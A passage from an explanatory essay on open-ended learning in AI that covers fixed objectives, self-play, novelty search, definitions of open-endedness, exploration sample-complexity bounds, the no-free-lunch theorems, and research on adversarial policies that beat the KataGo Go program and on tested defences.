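| Self-play | Changes | Changes with the opponent | Fixed by the game | Fixed set of policies |
| Novelty search | Changes | Changes with the archive | Fixed distance measure | Fixed descriptor |
| Goal exploration | Changes | Changes with the goal | Fixed | Fixed goal space |
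| HOLMES | Changes | Changes with the goal | Fixed | Grows as new autoencoders split off |

Every row contains something fixed, as the argument implies. But the rows differ greatly, and a fixed element matters only if it stops the learner from reaching some part of the search space.

### Can a fixed objective support endless learning?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce most of the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that only wants food has to recognise nuts, move well, plan where to bury them and remember the places. On this view, a simple objective can lead to complex abilities because the environment makes it hard to achieve. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments testing it.

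Evolution seems to support this argument. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and that one criterion has produced bacteria, oak trees and people. However, the traits that meet it keep changing, because organisms are part of each other's environment. Guttenberg and colleagues give the example of plants competing for sunlight. A plant gains by growing out of its neighbours' shade, so the pressure to grow taller doesn't stop at any fixed height.

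They argue that with a fixed task, the pressure eventually disappears. Suppose that each addition to an organism's machinery carries a penalty of 0.01, and that the *n*-th addition improves its performance by 1/*n*. Growth is beneficial until *n* = 100 and then stops. If competition instead makes every addition worth 0.1, growth is always beneficial. But competition alone may not be enough. In Guttenberg's earlier predator–prey simulation, complexity still levelled off at a point that depended on the mutation rate and the size of the system.

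*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) objects to using living things as examples of reward maximisation. It argues that they maximise entropy, a measure of disorder, within constraints that play a role similar to reward. But it also describes this as minimising a quantity called free energy, so it only replaces one function with another.

Machine learning also offers evidence that a learner can improve a great deal under a fixed loss. Guttenberg and colleagues collect results on images, speech and language in which error kept falling as the training data grew, provided the networks grew too. Ten times as much data roughly halved the error in image and speech recognition, and reduced it by about 14% in word-level language modelling. The loss function stayed the same throughout, and data and computing time limited further progress.

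Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, go further and prove that a fixed reward rule can support endless learning. They study bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. For each level of expected reward $\rho$, they define the "bit-equivalent" as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it:

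$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\;\mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown part of the environment, *A* is the agent's action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is that action's average reward, and $I(\theta;A)$ is the information the action carries about $\theta$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

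Most standard bandit problems fail this test. If a machine has eight levers, an agent needs at most 3 bits to name the best one, however long it plays. If there are infinitely many levers with unrelated payoffs, an agent that has made 1,000 pulls still needs at most about 10 bits, because it only has to name one of the levers it has tried.

Their open-ended example is like an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus some noise. A random switch loses 1 on average, but about one in six has a positive value. An agent that knew the values of 1,000 switches could turn on only the good ones and expect a reward of about 83. To do better, it would have to learn about more switches, which it could always do because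 the row is endless.

The result also holds for a version in which every reward is 0 or 1, so it doesn't depend on unlimited rewards. It holds only for some agents. Thompson sampling, a standard method that guesses the hidden values and acts as if the guess were true, fails because every guess contains infinitely many switches worth turning on. An agent that considers only a fixed number of switches also fails, because it runs out of things to learn. A modified form of Thompson sampling succeeds.

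So a static objective limits a learner only when the information that could improve the score runs out, and that depends on the environment as much as on the objective. Still, learning about the thousand-and-first switch is much like learning about the first, so this proof gives little reason to expect that an agent will invent new kinds of things.

### What an opponent changes

Training on altered inputs fits the second premise exactly. Return to the taxi program from the beginning, which multiplies distance by *w*, and suppose an opponent may change each recorded distance by up to 0.1 km. The worst-case loss is

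$$R(w)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big(x_i\,|w-2|+0.1\,|w|\big)^2.$$

| *w* | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 | 5.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 1.17 | 1.73 |

While *w* is below 2, the opponent raises the loss most by shortening the distances, and once *w* is above 2, by lengthening them. The training data therefore change as the program learns, but the loss function stays fixed. It is stricter than the original, but its formula still contains only *w* and the three original trips, so anyone could have drawn its curve before training started.

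An opponent that learns is different, because its current state depends on its earlier training. If a GAN's discriminator were always optimal, the generator's loss would again be a fixed function, lowest where the generated images match the real ones. Real discriminators lag behind, so there may be no single loss that both networks are lowering. Consider a game in which one player adjusts *x* to lower *xy* while the other adjusts *y* to raise it. If they take very small steps, they circle the solution and return almost exactly to where they began. If every step had lowered a shared loss, that loss would have to be lower than before at the same point, which is impossible.

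Balduzzi and colleagues call self-play open-ended because it generates a sequence of objectives and trains agents to master them, and they write that novelty search "cannot be reduced to a fixed objective". Their function $\phi(v,w)$ gives the result of agent *v* against opponent *w*. Fixing *w* turns the function into an objective for the learner *v* alone, so a game contains as many objectives as it has possible opponents.

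How much these objectives differ depends on the game. In a transitive game, where the result is the difference between two players' ratings, changing the opponent only subtracts a different constant from the learner's rating, so self-play doesn't change which strategy is best. Self-play can still make learning possible by keeping opponents near the learner's level. When the chance of winning follows the usual chess rating formula, the gradient is about 250 times smaller against an opponent the learner beats 99.9% of the time than against an equal.

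In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, the objectives conflict, so training against one opponent cannot replace training against the others. The learner may not have met enough opponents to show that the game is cyclic. A player who had met only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that paper was the best strategy.

Balduzzi and colleagues are therefore right that the loss changes, and in cyclic games no fixed opponent could replace the sequence of opponents. Their critics can reply that $\phi$ never changes. Guttenberg and colleagues think that a fixed game probably limits how much useful complexity any population of players can discover. They point out that an agent trained on the video game StarCraft cannot decide to take up knitting. But that limit can be very high. The rules of Go are short, yet within months self-play combined with search produced programs that beat the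 best human players.

### Is a score that depends on an archive fixed?

In the small maze used to explain novelty search, a robot that stopped at *x* scored 2.5, the average distance to its two nearest neighbours, which were 2 and 3 squares away. Once *x* is in the archive, the next robot to stop there has neighbours at distances 0 and 2 and scores only 1. The same behaviour now scores lower, so the loss has changed. But the same formula still computes the score from a behaviour and an archive, and only the archive is different.

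The third premise is true on this second description, but any changing rule becomes fixed if its history counts as one of its inputs. A woman who takes up chess at 20 and gardening at 60 could be following a fixed rule that turns experiences into interests. An argument that relies on this description applies to every possible learner, so it is not a specific criticism of novelty search.

The premise is stronger when the fixed element excludes something, as a behaviour descriptor can. Searches with the six-legged robot, for example, never found a way for it to roll onto its back, and updating the archive would not have made those searches reward such rolls for their own sake.

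MAP-Elites has a fixed objective in a more substantial sense. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, describe its aim as finding the best performer in every niche. If performance is never negative, one can add up the best scores over all the cells, counting an empty cell as zero. Suppose there are three cells, where the first holds a robot that scores 4, the second is empty, and the third holds a robot that scores 7, for a total of 11. A new robot that scores 3 would not replace the robot in the first or third cell, but in the second it raises the total to 14. The score a robot needs to be accepted changes as the cells fill and improve, but every accepted robot raises the same total, or leaves it unchanged if it scores zero in an empty cell.

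A fixed space can still be large, however. Starting from 1, the operations "double" and "add one" can produce every larger whole number. For example, doubling, adding one, doubling twice and adding one gives 13. Momennejad and Raileanu want to define open-ended intelligence by this kind of growth. An agent would have a small set of basic operations *P* and ways of combining them *C*, and would search $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$, the space of everything these can generate together. Momennejad and Raileanu object that existing methods mostly recall stored behaviours whole instead of taking them apart to build new ones.

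Their proposal also shows that a fixed rule can produce new results endlessly and still permanently exclude some kinds of result. Doubling and adding one, for example, will never produce ½, no matter how long the process runs.

### Bounded variety and drives that never settle

Guttenberg and colleagues' argument for limits does not depend on whether a formula counts as fixed. They observe that a generative model is trained to match a particular collection of data, so its variety can't usefully exceed that of the data. A curious agent has no such collection to match, but it can experience only what its environment can produce. This limit is tight in the games used to test curiosity, because their rules cannot change.

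They don't blame fixed losses for a lack of variety as such. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0 half the time and 10 half the time. A network that has to give one answer minimises its squared error by saying 5, which is never right. Now let it give several answers, by feeding it random numbers $\eta$ along with the question *x*, and count only the best one:

$$\tilde L = \min_{\eta}\, L\big(N(x,\eta),\,y\big).$$

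If the network *N* answers 0 for some random numbers and 10 for others, this loss can fall to zero. The loss is fixed, but it rewards variety. Guttenberg and colleagues caution that this method scales badly, because in a large output space few random answers land near the right one.

They also adopt Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan's distinction between homeostatic and heterostatic drives. A homeostatic drive has a resting point, so an agent that minimises surprise can sit in a dark room with nothing left to do. A heterostatic drive has no stable resting point because it contains a conflict, such as trying to predict the world accurately while also seeking out whatever makes those predictions fail. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) describes such an agent, which learned where its model of the world was likely to be wrong and went there.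 The agent developed a range of lifelike behaviours, such as turning towards objects, although the paper presents the work as a proof of principle.

Designers can also make a homeostatic drive more productive by adding a constraint that is hard to satisfy. For example, a surprise-minimising agent that firmly expects to be well fed would be surprised by hunger and would have to leave the dark room.

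A drive that never settles prevents an agent from stopping too early, but it doesn't enlarge the search space. Players of rock-paper-scissors, for example, can keep changing strategy forever even though they have only three to choose from.

The fourth premise, that the fixed element moves up a level, therefore holds in most of these cases, but moving it can still improve results a great deal. Replacing a fixed distance score with a fixed measure of novelty took Lehman and Stanley's hard maze from nearly always unsolved to nearly always solved. The argument implies that such methods will have a limit, but it gives no way to tell where the limit is or whether anyone will reach it.

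### Defining open-endedness

The term "open-ended" might serve as a standard for deciding when a method has escaped its limits. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022, but very few defined it. Some researchers meant an environment that keeps presenting new problems, and others meant an agent that keeps developing.

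Sigaud and colleagues define a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any moment, something the observer will consider new is still to come. Random noise can satisfy this definition. For example, a television showing static is open-ended for an observer who regards each pattern as new.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second condition. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The sequence is novel if, for any *t* and any later item *T*, there is an even later item *T′* that is harder to predict:

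$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps, so that for *t* < *t′* < *T*

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs unpredictable and never learns to understand them. An alien engineer with vast knowledge understands them all and finds none of them new. A student of engineering finds them both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended only for the student. Television static isn't open-ended for any observer, because there is nothing more to discover after learning how often each brightness occurs. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise isn't open-ended either, because each channel is new but what an observer learned from earlier ones doesn't help with it.

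The observer's loss has to stay fixed, and someone has to choose it without knowing the system. Otherwise, observers could ignore what the system produced and invent their own interesting sequence. This definition of open-endedness therefore still includes a fixed loss, although it belongs to the observer and not to the learner.

Zhu and Van Roy object that a system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. For example, a Go program that kept finding new ways to lose might be both. Their bit-equivalent counts only information that the agent needs to get a higher reward.

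The definitions give different verdicts on a program that learns Go by self-play and a curious agent that explores Montezuma's Revenge:

| Definition | Self-play at Go | Curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Sigaud and colleagues | Open-ended until new strategies run out | Open-ended until new experiences run out |
| Hughes and colleagues | Open-ended for people so far | Open-ended for a limited time |
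| Zhu and Van Roy | Not open-ended | Not open-ended |
| Momennejad and Raileanu | Not open-ended | Not open-ended |

The verdict on Go comes from Hughes and colleagues, who discuss AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals. Its moves surprised experts, and people who studied those moves did better against it, but it kept finding strategies that beat them. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions. Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only bandits, but if each complete strategy counts as one action, both games have a finite number of actions and therefore a highest possible bit-equivalent. Momennejad and Raileanu look for skills that an agent can recombine in quite different worlds, while each of these systems learns within a single game.

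No finite game can stay open-ended forever, so in practice it is more useful to ask how long it does. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by defining open-endedness over a time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a changing selection from 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month. Larger agents did better, as did agents trained on larger sets of tasks, which suggests that progress was limited by the size of the agent and the task space, not by the lack of a changing target.

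### What critics would use instead

Cisneros wants learning with no predefined objective. He looks for it in cellular automata and other systems that develop by their own internal rules, and uses measures of complexity to find promising ones. He insists that these measures must not become a new objective, since that would bring back the problems he set out to avoid. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a researcher who keeps the high-scoring systems and discards the rest has already carried out a round of selection, even if the systems do not optimize for the score.

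*Subjective functions* (2025) proposes letting agents write their own objectives. It expresses doubt that any single ultimate objective, including reproductive success, accounts for all intelligence, and argues that the important ability is making new ones. A higher-order function that depends on the agent's internal state, not on an outside task, would guide this process. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* similarly proposes that a system's next goal come from its own evaluation of the present one. In both proposals, goals can change without a designer's help, but they still change according to a rule that somebody has to supply.

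Others would give agents needs. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) starts from a body that the agent has to maintain. It adds a drive for control over future states, such as empowerment, because an agent with more options is more likely to meet needs it cannot yet foresee. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests combining several objectives with memory, communication and limited resources. One of his proposed experiments uses an environment where resources run out, so that an agent cannot stay forever in an otherwise stable routine. For example, an agent in a dark room without food would eventually have to leave to eat.

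The most ambitious proposal comes from Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, whose team includes the biologist Michael Levin. They start from a broad definition of intelligence, as the ability to solve problems in some space, and describe all intelligent systems in terms of three linked ideas:

- Stress is the gap between how things are and how they would best be.
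- Care is concern for relieving stress.
- Intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and find ways to relieve it.

On this account, one can compare very different beings by the size of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns, but probably can't care about an event 100 miles away in two months. People can work for outcomes they will not live to see. Doctor and colleagues call this range a "light cone" of care, and distinguish it from what the agent can physically bring about. For example, a chess player who has lost the queen and both rooks may still want a checkmate that needs them.

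The range can grow when agents share signals. Channels often connect neighbouring cells in a body, letting molecules pass directly between them. A cell that receives an injury signal this way can't distinguish it from a signal of its own injury, so the group responds as one and can pursue goals no single cell could represent, such as building an organ. Doctor and colleagues suggest that artificial agents could likewise sense other agents' stress as well as their own.

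An agent could then adopt the "meta-goal" of enlarging its goals, modeled on the bodhisattva, who in Buddhist tradition vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all living beings. Doctor and colleagues contrast this vow with a wish to own everything. That wish serves the fairly predictable desires of one individual, even though it sounds unlimited, while the needs of all other beings are endlessly varied.

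In terms of the four levels, the targets in this proposal would change with each being the agent tried to help, and new beings with new needs would keep enlarging the space. The rule, to relieve stress, would stay the same. Doctor and colleagues compare stress to a loss function. Their proposal therefore still has a fixed objective, but ties it to other agents who keep changing, much as competition does in evolution.

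It also leaves open the hardest practical question, how an agent would measure someone else's stress. A poor measure would bring back misspecification on a larger scale. Relieving one person's stress can also increase another's, and an article about the team's work on the website Buddhistdoor acknowledges that human values often conflict. The link between care and intelligence is partly a matter of definition, and the paper includes no experiment in which a wider range of care made an agent more capable.

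Doctor and colleagues criticize predefined goals, pointing out that every machine-learning method has a well-defined goal, but they do not make the step-by-step argument because they do not discuss adversarial training. Olaf Witkowski and colleagues developed the idea of care further in *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023). Its abstract describes a feedback loop of stress, care and intelligence that covers people, machines and combinations of the two, and draws ethical conclusions about how they should treat each other. The abstract does not mention loss functions, adversarial training or curiosity, so it gives no grounds for crediting the argument to Witkowski and colleagues.

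## Why very large search spaces defeat coverage

A fixed goal space or set of opponents does little harm if a method can cover all of it. Most spaces of practical interest are too large to cover, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Suppose a search divides each measurement into ten ranges and needs one trial for every combination of ranges. Two measurements give 100 combinations, and 20 give 10<sup>20</sup>. At a million trials a second, trying all 10<sup>20</sup> would take about three million years. Halving the width of each range would multiply that time by about a million. Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality, and Jiang and colleagues cite it as a reason why exploring by random action often wastes data.

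Spaces of rules grow even faster. Cisneros counts the possible cellular automata with two states per cell. In one dimension, if each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, there are eight possible neighbourhoods. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules, few enough to examine one by one. In two dimensions, if the next state depends on the cell and the eight cells around it, there are 512 neighbourhoods and 2<sup>512</sup> rules, or about 10<sup>154</sup>. In three dimensions, the number of rules has about 40 million digits.

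Random samples represent such a space poorly. In Conway's Game of Life, 140 of the 512 neighbourhoods produce a live cell. If a coin toss decides each outcome, the number of live outcomes is nearly always close to 256, and the chance of exactly 140 is about 8 in 10<sup>26</sup>. A program drawing a million rules a second since the Big Bang would probably not have found one with Life's proportion. Cisneros therefore draws the proportion first and then the outcomes. If every proportion were equally likely, about one rule in 500 would match Life's, but Life would still be only one of some 10<sup>129</sup> rules with that proportion.

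### Corridors and codes

A huge number of possible action sequences does not by itself make a problem hard. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) describes a test called Deep Sea, in which an agent starts in the top left corner of an *N* × *N* grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. It earns a reward of 1 only if it goes right every time. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, so the immediate rewards encourage the agent to go left.

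With *N* rows, an agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, so with 50 rows it would need about 10<sup>15</sup> attempts on average. But the agent can reach only 1,275 squares, each with two actions. If it kept a record and used every attempt to reach an untried action, it would try them all within 2,550 attempts. A count bonus encourages this kind of behaviour, provided the agent can find its way back to squares with untried actions.

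Experiments show the same gap. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a standard learning method could not solve grids deeper than about 14 rows within 100,000 attempts. For a method that seeks out actions with uncertain results, the number of attempts needed grew only with the square of the depth. It solved a 250-row grid in 99 of 100 runs, each within a million attempts. Acting at random would take about 10<sup>75</sup> attempts. *EUBRL* (2025) notes that exponentially many attempts are needed with both ε-greedy agents and Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions at random but favours those the agent rates highly.

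A lock with a 40-digit binary code opens only when every digit is right. All wrong entries give the same result, so each one rules out only a single code. Without repeats, finding the right code takes about 550 billion tries on average, or about six days at a million tries a second. With 80 digits, it takes about 19 billion years at the same rate. Recording past entries avoids repeats, which halves the average number of tries compared with random guessing. No exploration bonus can do better than that, because all untried codes are equally new and there is no learning progress until the lock opens.

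In reinforcement learning theory, a combination lock is a task that rewards only one exact sequence of actions. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021), describing such a task with fully visible states typically requires *K*<sup>*H*</sup> states, for *K* actions and *H* steps. A method whose requirements grow polynomially with the number of states is then no help, because that number grows exponentially with *H*.

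The lock becomes easy if a wrong step leads to a visibly different state. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner who sees itself jump to a "bad" chain of states can immediately discard many candidate policies. The thesis builds a version that disguises the states so that the learner cannot tell when it has gone wrong. The only sign of success is that the right sequence is rewarded three-quarters of the time instead of half, a difference that takes many repetitions to notice.

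Returning to saved states gave Go-Explore a large advantage in Atari games, but it would not help an agent here. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs disguised locks on which a simulator that can start from any state does not really help, and the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) reaches a similar result for a task that repeats one hidden key across successive blocks, where guessing the key takes a number of samples exponential in its length.

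In the worst case, an agent that cannot see the true state of its environment needs a number of samples exponential in the length of an episode to learn, but this happens when its observations carry no useful information. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number becomes polynomial if different hidden states lead to even slightly different observations.

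For example, suppose the lock tests one digit at a time and clicks 51% of the time if the digit is right and 49% if it is wrong. Fifty thousand tests per digit would almost certainly identify all 40 digits, for a total of two million tries. At a million a second, that takes two seconds instead of six days.

Liu and colleagues' method keeps every model of the environment that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and acts on the one that predicts the highest reward. It needs few samples but may need an impractical amount of computation, because planning under such uncertainty is very hard.

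### The price of preparing for every reward

Curious agents often explore before anyone has set them a task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much exploration would prepare an agent for any task that might follow. In their setting the agent first explores without rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. Their method has four steps:

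1. For each state, pretend that reaching it earns a reward, and learn policies that reach it as often as possible.
2. Follow policies picked at random from this collection and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate where each action leads from each state.
4. When the real reward arrives, plan with these estimates.

The method can neglect states that every policy almost never reaches, because they hardly affect the total reward. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved the last missing lower bound for environments whose rules may change from step to step. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and a permitted error of ε, the numbers of episodes needed in the worst case are as follows, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less when ε is small:

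| What the agent prepares for | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward from a list of moderate length | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward at all | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |

Preparing for every task therefore takes *S* times as many episodes as preparing for one, or 100 times as many in an environment with 100 states. Jin and colleagues calculate that an earlier method, which tries to spread the agent's visits as evenly as possible, would need a number of episodes that grows with *S*<sup>5</sup>.

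These results are encouraging for small mazes, because the number of episodes needed is polynomial in *S* and a good method can achieve it. But a room with 30 independent light switches has more than a billion states, so *S*<sup>2</sup> is more than 10<sup>18</sup>, and each additional switch multiplies *S*<sup>2</sup> by four. The bounds assume that learning about one state gives no information about any other, so an agent that can generalise from one switch to the next might need far fewer episodes.

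### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published theorems that seem to rule out good search methods. They showed that all methods that never repeat a trial do equally well when averaged over every possible problem on a finite space, with each problem given equal weight.

Three boxes that each contain a 0 or a 1 can be filled in eight ways. If a search for a 1 opens box A and finds a 0, four fillings remain. Box B contains a 1 in two of them, and so does box C, so the contents of A give no reason to prefer either. The same is true for any number of boxes and any rule for choosing the next one. Averaged over all possible fillings, novelty search, hill-climbing and picking at random are therefore equally good.

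A method can therefore beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others. Anyone who claims that curiosity or adversarial training works better in general has to specify for which problems.

The theorems average over every possible problem, and almost none of those has any pattern, so they do not imply that all methods are equally good on the problems people want to solve. Of all the ways to fill 1,000 boxes, for example, fewer than one in 10<sup>30</sup> has a description shorter than 900 bits. The theorems hold for spaces of any size, for three boxes as well as for 10<sup>154</sup> rules. They don't extend to every kind of adversarial training, however. Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that when the aim is to train a champion through self-play, some methods beat others on average over all games.

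### Novelty search in open spaces

Novelty search usually failed when Lehman and Stanley opened their maze to the space outside it. Suppose the maze covers a 10 by 10 area in the middle of a 100 by 100 field. Then 99% of the places where a robot could stop are outside the maze, and each counts as just as novel as a place inside. Rewarding novelty therefore does almost nothing to keep the search in the area where the exit is.

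In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) make the more general claim that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". They base this on earlier work and give no success rates, so the open maze is still the more concrete evidence.

An objective is not necessarily a better guide. On the website Picbreeder, people choose pictures they like and a program breeds new ones from them. Users produced a picture of a skull after 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley then made that picture the target of an automated search with the same underlying algorithm. The search failed to reproduce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. The comparison somewhat favours the users, who did not have to reach that particular skull and could have stopped at any picture they found interesting. Still, it shows that a target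 may help little in a large space, even when the algorithm can produce it.

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal-criterion novelty search to keep novelty search from getting lost. It gives no credit to a candidate that fails some basic requirement, and selects the rest for novelty. In the open maze, the requirement might be to stay inside the walls, which would rule out 99% of the field. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or selection for an objective.

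A minimal criterion restores direction to the search only if it removes useless behaviour and keeps the stepping stones. Choosing one that does both requires enough knowledge of the problem. If the criterion is too strict, no early candidate will meet it and there will be nothing to select, and if it is too loose, most of the open space remains. For the 40-digit lock, the only helpful criterion is the code itself.

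People can also direct the search as it runs. Woolley and Stanley let a user pick promising robots from a small group and then run a short novelty search from them. In the deceptive mazes, this was three to four times as efficient as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster in real time, including the time the user spent choosing. But these were the enclosed mazes, where novelty search already works, so the experiment doesn't show how much a user would help in an open space.

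### Keeping the best of several answers

Losses that count only the best of several random answers weaken for a similar reason. Guttenberg and colleagues compare them to minimal-criterion search, because both require only that a result be good enough. Researchers have used one such loss to predict video, counting only the future frame that the network predicts best.

Training on the best of many answers works when there are few options. But suppose that an answer consists of several numbers between 0 and 1, that the network's answers start out spread evenly, and that an answer is close if every number is within 0.1 of the target. With 100 answers, the chance that at least one is close is about 98% for two numbers, 3% for five and 0.001% for ten. With ten numbers, even the best answer is usually poor, so the network learns little from it. A network that already produces sensible answers will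 do better, because it concentrates them in a small part of the space.

Guttenberg and colleagues think generative adversarial networks cope better with many dimensions. The discriminator looks for one way in which the generated images still differ from real ones, and the generator then corrects that difference, so neither has to map the whole space. The difference can also be general, such as unrealistic lighting, which involves thousands of pixels at once.

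### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent does not have to cover the whole space, but it finds only the weaknesses that its own search reaches. The best-documented example is Go, a board game with about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. By 2022, programs trained by self-play had been much stronger than any human for years. That year, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

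"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict its replies, but could not read the network's parameters. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A new adversary loses every game to a program this strong, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as the adversary started to win.

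The first adversary beat KataGo by getting it to end games too early. It was trained with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers added a rule that prevented this mistake, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a new adversary that exploited an entirely different weakness. It steered KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged until too late, typically estimating its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of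 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This shows that self-play had left a large gap even at a superhuman level. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the weakness in three years of public use. Once the adversary had revealed it, a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

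KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. This made KataGo almost immune to the existing adversary. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program, which examined about 4,000 positions per move.

### Tests of three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether straightforward defences would hold. They trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more of the dangerous positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

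| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

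The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. The researchers then trained another adversary that had not taken part, using less than 5% as much computation as the defended program had used. This adversary achieved the 81% win rate in the table, but it won only 4% of games when the search was increased to 4,096 positions per move. The defence therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

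All nine rounds produced variations on the same trick. Human players barely notice the differences and can defend against any variation once they know the idea, but the programs seem to have learned each one separately. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer agreed that two of the later attacks, including the one on the vision transformer, belonged to the same class.

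The December 2023 version also had at least one weakness of another kind. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early stage of training to encourage it to explore, and it found a new way to make that version give away an advantage for nothing. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, with 6% as much computation as KataGo's training. This suggests that the weaknesses an adversary finds depend partly on where its training starts.

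The vision transformer result makes KataGo's original type of network an unlikely cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an agent that plays only against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges. They still think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, since defending against a known attack takes little computation. In the arms race, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

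Training against a more varied set of opponents does not always help much. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often a newly trained opponent can beat a frozen agent in a two-player game. Against agents trained with PSRO, a method that builds up a population of policies, new opponents won 97% of the time playing one side and 88% playing the other. Against agents that had simply learned side by side, the figures were 96% and 91%.

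The type of game also matters. *GARIP* (2026) tests methods meant to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. In one board game where strategies do not form cycles, plain self-play produced the agent that was hardest to exploit, and new opponents won only 25% of games against it. But those opponents had much less training than the agents they attacked, so a longer search might have found more weaknesses.

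Another approach is to search directly for situations that an agent handles badly. Samvelyan's MADRID does this in games, using quality-diversity search to collect varied situations without training an adversary to play whole games. This makes the search faster and more varied, but an empty part of the collection may still mean only that the search has not reached it.

### The objection from structure

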